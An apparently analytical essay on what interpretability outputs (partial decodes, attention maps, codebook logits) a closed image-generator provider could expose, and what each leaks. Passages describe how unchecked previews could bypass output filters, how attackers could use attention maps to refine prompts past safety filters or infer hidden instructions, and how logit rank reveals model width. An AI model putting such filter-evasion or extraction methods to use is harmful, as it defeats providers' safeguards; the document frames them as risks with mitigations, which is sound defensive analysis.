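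Google's interim images are successive drafts, not partly finished versions of a single image. Google describes them as images that the model generates while it reasons about the prompt, "to test composition and logic", and the last image in that phase is also the final one. If the cube is on the right in one draft and on the left in the next, the model has corrected its position between drafts, but the images don't show when the position settled within either draft. Showing that would require a separate series of partial decodes for each draft.

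Neither company documents a way to save a state and continue from it, so if the previews were labeled by step, researchers could see when a cube becomes visible but not when it's settled.

### What partial decodes give away

A single partial decode makes the production order obvious. A finished strip above a gray area means the generator works row by row, and a blocky but complete picture suggests a next-scale generator. Exact step numbers reveal how many steps the generator takes, so competitors could estimate roughly how far the company has sped it up. At full resolution, partial decodes can also show tokenizer artifacts, such as seams between patches, that an outsider could use to work out the patch size. If a provider returned latents as well as clean estimates, a competitor could compute the predicted noise at every step and train a model to copy it.

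The provider can avoid most of this by returning small pictures, say 128 pixels wide, at four fixed points, such as 10, 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through generation. This hides the seams and the exact step count, but a detector can still find a large cube at that size. The provider could also run the detector itself and return only labels, boxes and confidences.

For the restart test, the provider can save the unfinished state on its own servers, continue from it, and send the researcher only finished images. This is probably the best version of the output, because it measures when features of the image settle and returns only what the product already returns. The finished images would still reveal the order in which the model produces a picture. If all continuations from the halfway point have nearly identical top halves and different bottom halves, anyone can infer that the model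 works from top to bottom. No reduced form of the output can hide this, since the comparison depends on it, so a provider that won't disclose the order can't really offer this test.

### Checking pictures that aren't finished

Partly finished images can weaken safeguards, because blocking a finished picture achieves little if the provider has already sent out an almost finished one.

According to OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5, a language model screens the request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, trained to reason about safety policies, then checks all text and images that go into the generator, and later checks "the final output image" before the user sees it. The card doesn't mention previews. The API guide says that OpenAI filters all prompts and generated images, but it's unclear whether this means previews get their own check. A preview sent before the final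 image exists can't have waited for the check on that image.

The card's test results give an idea of how much depends on this. OpenAI wrote prompts specifically to produce images that violate its policies, and recorded what happened:

| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Flare | Images 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 75.2% | 79.4% | 77.0% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| Unsafe image shown | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |

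OpenAI points out that these figures don't measure how often unsafe images appear in normal use, because the prompts are adversarial. The differences in the last row aren't statistically significant.

The "blocked" row combines requests that OpenAI stopped before generation with images that it stopped afterward, and the card doesn't separate them. Only the images in the second group ever existed in unfinished form. In the worst case, where all of the blocks for Sunburst happened after generation, an interface that released unchecked partial decodes would raise the share of unsafe images that get out on this test from 1.09 percent to about 23 percent. For sexual content, where the stack blocks 89.1 percent of the prompts, the share would rise from 0.52 percent to nearly 90 percent. The true numbers would be lower, perhaps much lower, but even a fraction of that increase would be unacceptable.

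The provider can fix this by keeping all intermediate images on its servers until the final image passes the provider's checks, and deleting them or locking them away if it fails. Customers who use previews to make an app feel faster wouldn't like this, because the previews would arrive too late to help. Researchers would lose almost nothing, since they don't need to watch an image form live to measure when a cube turns red. The wait would also be short, as OpenAI says that complex prompts can take up to two minutes.

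Checking each intermediate as it appears is a weaker substitute, because an unfinished state can look harmless and still contain the picture. The latents in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* encoded facial attributes that nobody could see in them. *Kingfisher* shows the same problem for next-scale generators, because someone who obtained the first few grids of a blocked picture could use an open model with the same tokenizer to fill in the rest. Anything from which an image can be rebuilt therefore needs the same check as the image, including latents, grids of image tokens, and the vectors that go into a diffusion head.

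Checking only the final image isn't enough, because an intermediate image can contain something the final one doesn't, such as a figure who is naked in an early version and clothed in the last. After the final image passes, the provider should also run the output check on any intermediates that are clear enough to judge. With restarts, each continuation produces a new final image that needs its own check. If any of these images fails, the provider should also withhold the partial decode of the state they share.

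Partial images need provenance marks too. OpenAI embeds an invisible SynthID watermark in its images, including those from the API. An image decoded 95 percent of the way through generation is nearly the finished picture, but it won't have a watermark if the provider adds one only at the end.

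## Attention from image regions to prompt words

Partial decodes can show when a cube turns red, but not whether the generator was using the word "red" in that region. Attention weights come closer to showing this, and they provide much of the evidence that words map to regions in diffusion models.

### Building a map for one word

In the separate prompt-attention layers of the older diffusion designs, each head computes a *query* vector qₚ for image position p and a *key* vector kⱼ for prompt word j. The better the two match, the more weight the word gets:

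αₚⱼ = exp(qₚ·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(qₚ·kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector. The sum runs over the whole prompt, so the weights at one position add up to one. (Strictly, it runs over tokens, so a long word can count several times, and markers such as the one that opens the prompt get a share too.)

For a given attention head, the weights for "red" at all positions form a grid showing where in the picture the head attends to that word. There is one grid for every head, layer and step, and the usual way to get a single map is to enlarge them all to the same size and average them.

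*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) mapped attention from image regions to prompt words in Stable Diffusion 2.0. Its method, DAAM, adds up the attention grids for each word into a map, then keeps every pixel that reaches a set fraction of the map's highest value. The paper tested DAAM on 100 pictures generated from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with randomly swapped nouns, which describe scenes that were probably absent from the model's training data. It compared the results with outlines that two annotators drew by hand around the objects named in the captions.

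With the cutoff at 40 percent of the maximum, the maps and outlines had an average overlap score of 60.7 out of 100 for ordinary captions and 58.3 for swapped ones. A mask covering the whole picture scored 21.1 and 19.3. CLIPSeg, a network trained to outline whatever a text describes, scored 71.6 and 70.9. The maps did well for a by-product of generation that nobody trained to outline anything. But the whole-picture mask is an easy baseline, and the shuffled-prompt control would be a harder test.

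The map of a color word tends to extend beyond the object it describes. Across 1,000 further prompts, an adjective's map covered 78 percent of its noun's map on average, but the noun's map covered only 62 percent of the adjective's. This seems to be partly a property of the model and not just a flaw in the maps. When Tang and colleagues changed "blue car" to "green car" or "red car" and reused the attention maps to keep the layout fixed, the street changed color too. If the map for "red" extends past the cube, the word may be affecting the background.

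Similar objects also interfere with each other. For pairs such as a giraffe and a zebra, the two maps had an overlap score of 46.7, compared with 22.9 for unrelated pairs. Pictures with heavily overlapping maps contained both objects at most 36 percent of the time, while those with little overlap did so more than 70 percent of the time. A cube and a sphere are similar enough that a researcher should expect some interference between them.

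### What averaging hides

Xiao and Legrady recorded the maps at each step because an average over all steps can't show how a map moves during generation. They also compared the maps for pairs of words. They took the smaller of the two values at each point to find where the maps overlap, and they subtracted one map from the other. For "a red apple on a wooden table", subtracting the map for "table" from the map for "apple" isolates the apple, even though both words get attention there. Subtracting "blue" from "red" would be useful for the cube prompt because it removes whatever the two maps have in common, such as a general bias toward the middle.

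Averaging over heads loses information too. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) tried using only the heads most relevant to a concept. To find these heads, they measured each head's attention to one word from each of 34 concepts while the model generated random images, and counted how often each concept got the most attention. They then tested the 30 heads (out of 128) most relevant to animals on 100 pictures of single animals from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

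The 30 selected heads reached an average overlap score of 0.777, against 0.754 for DAAM with all heads. The 30 least relevant heads scored 0.617. Heads clearly differ, but the advantage over plain averaging depends on how many are selected. With the same cutoff, 20 selected heads scored 0.700 and 40 scored 0.741, both below DAAM. Park and colleagues chose 30 on the same benchmark they used for the comparison, so some of the 0.023 gain may not carry over to other pictures.

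In a more interesting example, which has no score, the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse for a prompt about "a mouse and other office objects". The animal heads matched "mouse" to the rodent, the electronics heads matched it to the device, and the average over all heads covered both. An interface that returns only averages would hide this confusion.

Word maps can also help in studying how a generator's pictures change with the gender given in the prompt. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, generated pictures from prompts that differed only in the gender of a person, and used attention to sort the objects in them into five groups by how they depended on the prompt. Objects that the prompt named appeared in similar combinations for all genders, while objects that the model added appeared at different rates. An auditor of a closed generator would also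 want to distinguish objects the prompt named from objects the model added.

### When prompt and picture share one attention budget

In newer generators that put the prompt and image in one sequence, each image patch divides its attention among both the prompt words and the image patches. A weight of 0.06 on "red" therefore isn't comparable to the same weight in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, where a patch divides its cross-attention among the prompt words only.

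Image regions attend to prompt words in both diffusion and autoregressive generators. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), by Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes an open model with 80 billion parameters as "autoregressive", but the model generates only text token by token. It generates images by diffusion, and each image position attends to everything before the image and to every other position within it. In a generator that draws an image row by row, a patch can attend only to the prompt and to the patches already drawn.

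To get a comparable number, the provider has to separate out the prompt's part and rescale it:

share of "red" within the prompt = α_red / (sum of α over all prompt words)

If a patch puts 0.06 of its attention on "red", 0.24 on the rest of the prompt and 0.70 on other patches, the prompt's share is 0.30 and "red" gets 0.06 / 0.30 = 20 percent of it. A softmax over the prompt alone would give the same 20 percent, because the common denominator cancels.

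The provider should return the prompt's share of attention along with the rescaled value, because rescaling can exaggerate negligible weights. Suppose one head gives the prompt 0.50 of its attention and "red" 0.10, while a second gives the prompt 0.01 and "red" 0.009. The rescaled values for "red" are 20 and 90 percent, which average to 55 percent. Adding the weights across heads before rescaling gives 0.109 / 0.51, or 21 percent. This is the better summary because the second head gives the prompt so little of its attention.

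The prompt's share of attention also falls as the generator adds patches to the picture. If a row-by-row generator spread its attention evenly, a ten-token prompt would get 10 percent of it after 90 patches and 4 percent after 240. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but *Anchor Token Matching* (2025) reports that in LlamaGen the earliest image tokens attend most strongly to the text. Without rescaling, the map for every word would tend to be brightest at the top of the picture.

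An autoregressive model predicts each token from the position before it, so the attention weights used to predict a patch are those at the previous patch's position. An attention map that ignores this is shifted by one patch.

### Autoregressive generators look nearby

Most of the attention that doesn't go to the conditioning seems to go to nearby patches. In *Understand Before You Generate*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined attention in LlamaGen-B at various layers and positions and found that the highest weights consistently went to neighboring patches and to the first token, which holds the conditioning. Both *Anchor Token Matching* and *Make It Efficient* (2025) describe a related pattern in LlamaGen, in which attention is strong for the preceding token and rises again at regular intervals. In *Anchor Token Matching* the interval is 32 tokens, the width of the grid, so the peaks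 fall on patches directly above the current one.

The version that Yue and colleagues studied takes a category, such as a dog breed, instead of a written prompt, so its conditioning is a single token. Their result can't show how a generator divides its attention among the words of a prompt. It may not even show that the conditioning matters as much as its attention weight suggests, for reasons given below.

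The first patch of the cube may take its color from the word "red", and later patches may copy it from the patches above and to the left. The attention map for "red" would then be bright along the cube's upper left edge and dark inside, even though the word determined the color of the whole cube. A researcher used to attention maps from diffusion models could easily conclude that the finding did not hold.

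In most language networks, the vector for "cube" in "red cube" already contains information from the words before it, including "red", so an image patch can pick up the color by attending to "cube".

### Equal weights, unequal influence

Even a correctly rescaled weight covers only half of what attention does. The head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the word, and adds up the results:

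output at p = Σⱼ αₚⱼ · f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the vector at word j, and f is a learned transformation that turns it into the *value vector*, which the head passes on. If f(xⱼ) is short, the word contributes little no matter how much attention it gets.

Suppose a patch gives a weight of 0.4 each to "red" and "a", and that value vectors have only two entries:

| Word | Weight | Value vector | Its length | Contribution (weight × length) |
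|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.4 | (3, 4) | 5 | 2.0 |
| "a" | 0.4 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A map of weights would show the two words as equals, but "red" moves the patch's vector ten times as far.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that this happens in BERT, a language model. BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to the markers that separate passages, but the value vectors of those tokens are short, so their contributions are generally small. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the weights showed almost no relation to how common a word was. In a translation model, measuring contributions instead of weights gave better matches between German and English words.

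Every position can see LlamaGen's conditioning token, so part of the large weight on it could be attention that a head doesn't need elsewhere. The maps from Yue and colleagues don't settle this because they show weights rather than contributions.

Contribution scores can also mislead, because they leave out the direction of each vector. If "blue" had the same weight of 0.4 as "red" and its value vector were (−3, −4), both words would score 2.0, but their contributions would cancel completely. A later layer may also make no use of an earlier layer's output.

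### Does attention explain anything?

Language model researchers have argued about this since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported two problems. The paper studied networks that process a text and then use attention to combine the results into an answer.

The first problem was that attention correlated only modestly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the answer changes when the word is removed. On movie reviews, the correlation with that measure was about 0.3. The second problem was that very different weights could produce the same answer, so a heavily weighted word wasn't necessarily the reason for it. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the prediction unchanged at 0.01.

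Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but objected to the second. A network learns its attention weights together with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand for a single review don't show that a trained network could have worked that way. They also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

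Experiments supported this. On two news datasets, making all attention weights equal barely reduced performance, so those datasets can't be used to settle the question. On movie reviews, a simpler network that processed each word in isolation scored 0.905 when given the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently, so the learned weights clearly contained useful information about which words matter.

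Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is no fail-safe indicator, which falls between the two main positions in the debate. That seems right, and it probably holds for image generators too. But the debate doesn't transfer directly. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes both main positions as resting primarily on experiments, and those experiments used small text classifiers that give a single answer. In the first Stable Diffusion models, the prompt affects the picture only through attention, so attention has to matter there. Whether a *particular* weight matters is an open question, which can be tested by changing something at that place and seeing what happens to the picture.

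### LoCo: a contribution map with a causal test

*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* does this for next-scale generators. Its method, LoCo, has four steps:

1. For a concept such as "The Batman", write many prompts that contain it, and for each one a neutral twin. "The Batman walking in a snowy forest" becomes "a person walking in a snowy forest".
2. At every layer, scale and position, multiply the attention weights on the concept's words by their value vectors, add these up within each head, join the results from all heads into one long vector, and take its length.
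3. Average this score over the prompts and rank all combinations of layer, scale and position.
4. Generate again from the original prompt, but at the top 5 percent of these places, let attention read the neutral prompt instead.

If the concept disappears and the rest of the picture stays, the score has found places that matter. (The score leaves out the last part of f, which mixes the heads together, so it isn't quite the same as the measure that Kobayashi and colleagues used.)

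A test of this on Infinity-8B used 4,703 prompts known for producing inappropriate images. Detected nudity fell from 211 cases to 55 with no training, and images classified as violent fell from 1,282 to 251.

But the swap also damaged ordinary pictures. The researchers generated images from 10,000 everyday captions and computed FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones. With the nudity swap, FID rose from 29.32 to 52.42, and the pictures matched their captions less well. The paper describes the rest of the scene as "fully intact", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Fine-tuning the model only at the top-ranked places worked much better, with 75 detections and an FID of 29.90. So the places were probably well chosen, and swapping the prompt there is a crude way to intervene.

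The best evidence for the ranking comes from a control on 500 prompts. The researchers intervened at the top 5 percent of places, the bottom 5 percent or a random 5 percent, and measured how well the pictures matched the target concept and the background:

| Where they intervened | Match with target concept | Match with background |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Bottom 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
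| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Top 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

Changing the bottom places did nothing, and changing random ones harmed the background more than the concept. Only changing the top places removed the concept selectively. It's unclear whether this control used the prompt swap or fine-tuning. The paper gives the same 0.185 when it discusses localized fine-tuning, and the use of fine-tuning here would explain why the background changed so little.

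The ranking for a given concept was also stable, with the top places overlapping by about 90 percent between seeds and 84 percent between prompts. The overlap between different concepts was only 4 percent. A provider could therefore measure a concept's map once and expect it to hold for later requests.

The paper presents HunyuanImage 3.0 as a second next-scale model, on which nudity detections fell from 652 to 80. But according to Tencent's report, the image part of that model is a diffusion model, so it has no sequence of coarse and fine token grids to rank. LoCo's formula also assumes that the weights on the prompt add up to one, which isn't true when prompt and image share their attention. The "scales" might have been denoising steps, but the paper doesn't explain this. Without an explanation, the HunyuanImage results are weak evidence about next-scale generators, and most of the evidence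 for LoCo comes from Infinity.

### The cube test

With contribution maps from all three models, the test of the first finding is simple. A segmentation program outlines the cube and the sphere in each finished picture. Let R_cube be the average contribution of "red" over the cube's patches, and R_sphere the same for the sphere. Then

preference = (R_cube − R_sphere) / (R_cube + R_sphere)

is 1 if only the cube draws on "red", 0 if there is no difference, and negative if the sphere draws on it more. With contributions of 0.06 and 0.02, the preference is 0.5. The 144 versions of the prompt put each color on both sides, so a general bias to the left or right cancels out, and shuffling the maps between prompts shows how large a preference could arise by chance.

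For a row-by-row generator, the researcher should also compute the preference separately for the first few patches of each object. If the preference is high in those patches and close to zero in later ones, the word still determines the region, and the color then spreads from patch to patch. Without this check, the open autoregressive model could fail a test that it should pass, and the researcher would wrongly conclude from the three-model comparison that the finding is specific to diffusion.

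### What an attention array gives away

The dimensions of a raw attention array alone reveal a good deal about the generator. If they are 40 × 24 × 4,096 × 180, the generator has 40 layers, 24 heads in each layer and 4,096 image positions, which also gives the patch size. A fifth dimension would give the number of steps. If the array includes attention between patches, its zeros reveal the order in which the generator produces them, because a row-by-row generator, for example, can't attend to patches it hasn't produced yet.

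The word axis can be more sensitive because it can reveal hidden prompt text. The example prompt has ten words, so an array with 180 columns means that the generator received a lot of text that the user didn't write. Labeling the columns would reveal that text. Without labels, an outsider could still send many different prompts and look for columns that never change, which probably belong to a fixed hidden instruction. If one of these columns has high values for faces whenever there are people in the picture, that gives a hint about the instruction's content.

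An image generator may receive text the user didn't write, such as a rewritten prompt, a company's house style or a safety instruction. HunyuanImage 3.0 interprets and rewrites the prompt in a "thinking" phase before drawing. Its image positions can attend to everything earlier in the sequence, so the word axis of its attention array can include the reasoning as well as the final description. Sharing the attention array of a closed model built this way would reveal its reasoning, even if the company had decided not to show it.

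Hidden safety instructions are more worrying, because someone who knows the wording can write prompts to get around it. Attention maps could also help an attacker refine a prompt. If a euphemism gets past the filter, its map shows whether the generator connected it to the intended part of the picture, and the attacker can keep trying words until one works.

Attention maps can also show the outline of an image that the provider blocked. In the LoCo experiments, the combined map for nudity often had the shape of a human figure. The provider should therefore withhold the maps until the final image passes its checks, as with partial decodes.

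Attention reveals less about the training data, but probably still something. If an obscure artist's name makes large contributions across the picture and an invented name doesn't, the training data probably included captions with the real name.

### One map per word that the user wrote

A provider could avoid most of these leaks by doing the calculation itself. For each word in the user's prompt, it would return one contribution map of fixed size, say 16 by 16, combined over all heads, layers and steps. The example prompt would produce ten maps, regardless of the generator's architecture.

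Layers differ in how long their vectors are, so the provider should first turn each contribution into a share:

share of word j at p = |αₚⱼ · f(xⱼ)| / Σᵢ |αₚᵢ · f(xᵢ)|

The bars stand for the length of a vector, and the sum includes everything the position attends to, including other patches and hidden text. The provider then averages the shares over layers, heads and steps. The shares for the user's words will usually add up to less than one, and an outsider can't tell how much of the remainder went to hidden text, markers or the picture itself. Researchers would want the prompt's total share as an additional map. Releasing that map is riskier, since a total that falls steadily from top to bottom suggests a row-by-row generator.

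If a prompt is rewritten so that "red" becomes "crimson", there may be no column for "red". The provider could match each word to its replacement, but the researcher would then be testing the matching as well as the generator. It would be better to let researchers turn rewriting off and, when it stays on, to mark the word as "not passed on" instead of returning a guess.

These maps are enough for the cube test, as long as the objects are large. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide, each cell covers 64 by 64 pixels, so small objects and thin edges disappear, and the extra check on an object's first patches becomes rough. The maps also can't show:

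- whether different heads read a word in different ways, as with the mouse;
- when a word has its effect, unless the provider returns separate maps for a few stages;
- which layers and scales carry a concept, so nobody outside could repeat the LoCo ranking;
- how much patches copy from their neighbors.

Researchers also have to trust that the provider calculated the maps correctly. Publishing the reduction code would help, because anyone could run it on Stable Diffusion and Janus-Pro and compare the reduced maps with the full arrays. Researchers would need to run it on those models anyway, since the three models' maps are only comparable if they are all reduced in the same way.

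## Scores over the image codebook

In a generator with a codebook, the logits measure a prompt word's effect on the picture more directly than attention maps do. Attention maps show where the generator attends to the word "red", but the word may have little effect there. With the logits, a researcher can compare how likely each token of the finished picture was with "red" in the prompt and how likely the same token would have been without it.

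### Which generators have scores

LlamaGen computes 16,384 logits at each of 256 positions, or about 4.2 million for one small picture. A next-scale generator computes them for a whole grid at a time. A generator with a diffusion head has no codebook, so it computes no such logits.

Infinity, the next-scale generator from the LoCo experiments, scores individual bits rather than whole codebook entries. A larger codebook can reproduce pictures better, but it also makes the last step of the network larger. According to *Infinity* (2024), a codebook of 2³² entries and a final vector of 2,048 numbers would require 8.8 trillion weights in that step. Infinity instead describes each patch with a string of bits, where every possible string counts as a codebook entry, and predicts whether each bit is positive or negative. With 32 bits, the last step needs only 0.13 million weights.

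To get the probability of a whole token, a researcher multiplies the probabilities of its bits. If a token had three bits with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability would be 0.36. The measures below therefore also work for bitwise generators when summed over the bits. *DiverseAR* (2025), which builds on Infinity, already tracks the proportion of bits that are still random at each scale.

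### Entropy and information

*Entropy* measures how undecided the model is before it draws a token. If pₖ is the probability of codebook entry k at position i, then

Hᵢ = −Σₖ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

This is 0 if one token has all the probability. With 16,384 equally likely tokens it reaches its maximum, log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits.

The *information* in a token measures how surprising the token was once the program had drawn it:

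Iᵢ = −log₂ p(xᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens)

A token with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits. Entropy is the average information per token at a position, weighted by the model's probabilities, so a single unlikely token can carry more than 14 bits even though the entropy can't exceed 14.

*Ada-TokenCom* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncertain LlamaGen-L's token predictions were for 1,000 photographs, because a sender who can predict image tokens needs fewer bits to transmit them. Given the photo's category, the model averaged 11.22 bits per token, equivalent to an even choice among about 2,400 tokens. Early tokens carried more information than later ones, because the model predicts later tokens from more of the picture.

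The entropy at a step can be high even when the content of the picture is largely settled. Suppose 1,000 codebook entries all decode to slightly different gray textures, and the model spreads its probability evenly over them. The entropy is then about 10 bits, although every choice produces the same gray wall. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* notes that image generators need to draw from many more candidate tokens than language models do to avoid flat, oversmoothed pictures. Near-duplicate entries may be part of the reason.

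The number of bits also depends on the tokenizer. An older generator, Taming Transformers, needed only 8.09 bits per token in the same test, with a codebook of the same size. *Ada-TokenCom* attributes this to better predictions by a larger model. But the two generators use different tokenizers, so some of the gap may come from how the tokenizers use their codebooks. Comparing the raw entropy of a closed model with that of Janus-Pro would have the same problem.

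### What high entropy marks

Comparing regions within one picture avoids that problem, but the findings on which regions have high entropy don't agree.

*Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* found low entropy in simple areas such as solid colors, and high entropy in objects, structures and textures. It also found that drawing tokens more randomly where entropy was very low improved the pictures and barely affected how well they matched the prompt. Drawing tokens less randomly where entropy was high improved the match. This suggests that much of what a prompt asks for depends on the high-entropy tokens.

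Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the earlier study, found a less consistent pattern in *Group Critical-Token Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Image Generation*. High entropy fell mainly on the background in one example and on the subject in another. The *change* in entropy from one patch to the next was consistently largest along the outlines of objects and between different regions. They then trained a generator by reinforcement learning on only 30 percent of its tokens, and it did better than when trained on all of them. But steep changes in entropy were only one of their three criteria for choosing the tokens, so this result is weak evidence about entropy in particular.

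The 1,000 photographs in *Ada-TokenCom* showed a third pattern, with low entropy in the middle of the picture, where the main object usually is. This could be because the model knew the object's category and had already seen the real tokens above it. A text-to-image model halfway through generating a picture has a text prompt and the tokens it has generated itself instead.

Entropy probably changes sharply at the edges of the cube and the sphere. An entropy map could help outline the objects, but it can't show which words they depend on.

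### What the word "red" adds

For that, the researcher needs the *log-ratio* of a token's probability with and without the word:

Lᵢ = log₂ [ p(xᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens) / p(xᵢ | prompt without "red", earlier tokens) ]

The program first generates a picture from the full example prompt and keeps its tokens. It then runs these tokens through the network twice, once with the full prompt and once with "a cube to the left of a blue sphere", and looks up the probability of each token in the picture. Each run is fast because a transformer can process a finished sequence in a single pass instead of one token at a time.

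With made-up numbers for a row-by-row generator, the result might look like this:

| Patch | Probability with "red" | Without "red" | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patch of the cube | 0.020 | 0.0025 | 3.0 bits |
| Later patch of the cube | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.3 bits |
| Table next to the cube | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.3 bits |
| Sphere | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 bits |

"Red" made the first cube patch eight times as likely. It hardly affected the later patch, because by then the model's input already included red patches above and to the left. Such copying can make attention maps misleading, but log-ratios avoid the problem if the researcher adds them up over all positions. The sum is the log-ratio for the entire picture, so it includes the word's effect on the early patches, whose color the later ones copy. A log-ratio is negative if the word made a token less likely.

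The logits should come from before guidance, which would exaggerate the word's effect.

Small errors in each token's score also add up over a picture. In the *Ada-TokenCom* test, LlamaGen-L needed 11.33 bits per token without the category and 11.22 with it, a difference of about 28 bits over the picture's 256 tokens. That is more than the category can account for. If the model's probability for a picture without a category were a true average over all 1,000 categories, naming the right one could make the picture at most 1,000 times as likely, a gain of about 10 bits. The model's predictions without a category must therefore be slightly worse than they should be in most positions. A total of 28 bits for "red" could contain a similar error, so the researcher should compare the cube with the sphere in the same picture, where much of the error should cancel, and shuffle the maps between prompts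 as before.

### The same measure for a diffusion model

A diffusion model doesn't choose from a list, so there are no probabilities to look up. It also doesn't output the likelihood of a finished picture, but one can work this out from how well the model removes noise.

*Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (2023) derived an exact relation between the probability density of a picture and the error that a perfect denoiser makes on noisy versions of it. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, used this to measure what a word contributes. They add noise to the picture and let the model predict the noise twice, with and without the word. If knowing "red" helps the model tell the noise apart from the cube, then the word carries information about the cube. For position j, the formula is

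Lⱼ = ½ ∫ average of [ (εⱼ − ε̂ⱼ without "red")² − (εⱼ − ε̂ⱼ with "red")² ] dα

Here ε is the true noise, ε̂ is the predicted noise, and α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, log(aₜ² / bₜ²). The average is over many random draws of noise, and the integral adds up the improvement over all noise levels. Suppose the relevant noise levels span 20 units of α, and the word lowers the squared error at one position from 0.50 to 0.46 on average. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the result is ½ · 0.04 · 20 = 0.4 nats, or about 0.6 bits after dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

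Kong and colleagues give a second version, which uses the squared difference between the two predictions. It varies less between draws of noise, and they found it generally more useful. But it is never negative, so it can't show that a word made something less likely.

In experiments with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the maps located adjectives such as "red", adverbs and verbs more effectively than attention maps did. They were also better at indicating whether changing a word would change the picture. When matching pictures to captions with the right attributes, the method chose correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for an earlier method that used the denoising error directly. *DiffusionPID* (2024) extends the approach to how several words share information about the same pixels.

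The relation holds exactly only for a perfect denoiser. A real model makes errors in both runs, so the estimate could be too high or too low, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge.

Autoregressive and diffusion models also distribute credit differently over an object, and no better estimate will remove this difference. The autoregressive log-ratio depends on the earlier tokens, so it puts most of the credit for "red" on the first patches of the cube. A diffusion model denoises the whole cube at once and spreads the credit over it. Researchers should therefore compare sums over each object instead of the shapes of the maps. With that adjustment, the log-ratio is a better basis for the three-model comparison than entropy because it works without a codebook. For a generator with a diffusion head, the provider can apply the denoising formula to the head at each position.

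### How logits reveal the width of the model

Raw logits give away more than the information about one picture. Write v for the final vector at a position and h for how many numbers it contains, which is the *width* of the model. The network multiplies v by a fixed matrix W, with one row for each codebook entry:

logits = W · v

All 16,384 scores are weighted sums of the same h numbers. For example, suppose a model has a width of 2 and a codebook of four entries, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the logits (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). The vector (2, 3) produces (2, 3, 5, −1), which is twice the first set of logits plus three times the second. Every other vector also produces a weighted sum of those two sets.

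An outsider can collect many logit vectors and count how many of them are independent, meaning not mixtures of the others. This number is the *rank* of the collection, and it can't exceed h. If it stops growing at 4,096 while new vectors keep coming in, the width is almost certainly 4,096. (Rounding errors make real vectors slightly independent, so in practice one looks for a sharp drop in the size of the independent components.)

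Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to language models that OpenAI was selling. They spent $1 to find that ada's width was 1,024 and $2 to find that babbage's was 2,048. Recovering the two models' final matrices, up to a linear transformation that no outsider can determine, cost $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800, and they estimated that recovering the final matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths but asked them not to publish those of gpt-3.5-turbo.

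Most of that expense came from restrictions in the API, which returned only the five highest log-probabilities. But the API also let customers add a *bias* to any token's score, so the researchers could push other tokens into the top five and reconstruct the full list. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Returning probabilities instead of logits wouldn't have helped. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) showed in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the same limit applies to probabilities, and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

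An image generator would make this much easier, because each picture contains thousands of positions. A 64-by-64 grid yields 4,096 logit vectors. If the width is also 4,096, one picture isn't quite enough, because the outsider can't tell whether the width or the number of vectors limited the rank. A second picture brings the total to 8,192 vectors, and if the rank is still 4,096, the outsider can conclude that the width is the limit. This works only if the codebook has more than 4,096 entries, because the rank can't exceed the number of scores in each vector either. Pictures with large plain backgrounds might require a few more, because the vectors for those areas are probably very similar.

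Guidance does not prevent this attack, because guided logits are a mixture of two logit vectors and so are still W times some vector. Bitwise generators are safe from it because they produce so few scores per position. Infinity, with 32 bits, has at most a few dozen, far fewer than its width.

### Hiding the width

A provider can hide the width by returning scores for a fixed subset of fewer than h tokens. Suppose it always returns scores for the same 1,000 tokens. Those scores depend on only 1,000 rows of W, so the rank stops at 1,000 whether the width is 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192. An outsider learns only that the width is probably at least 1,000. The subset has to be the same for every customer, because otherwise people could score the same picture with different subsets and combine the results.

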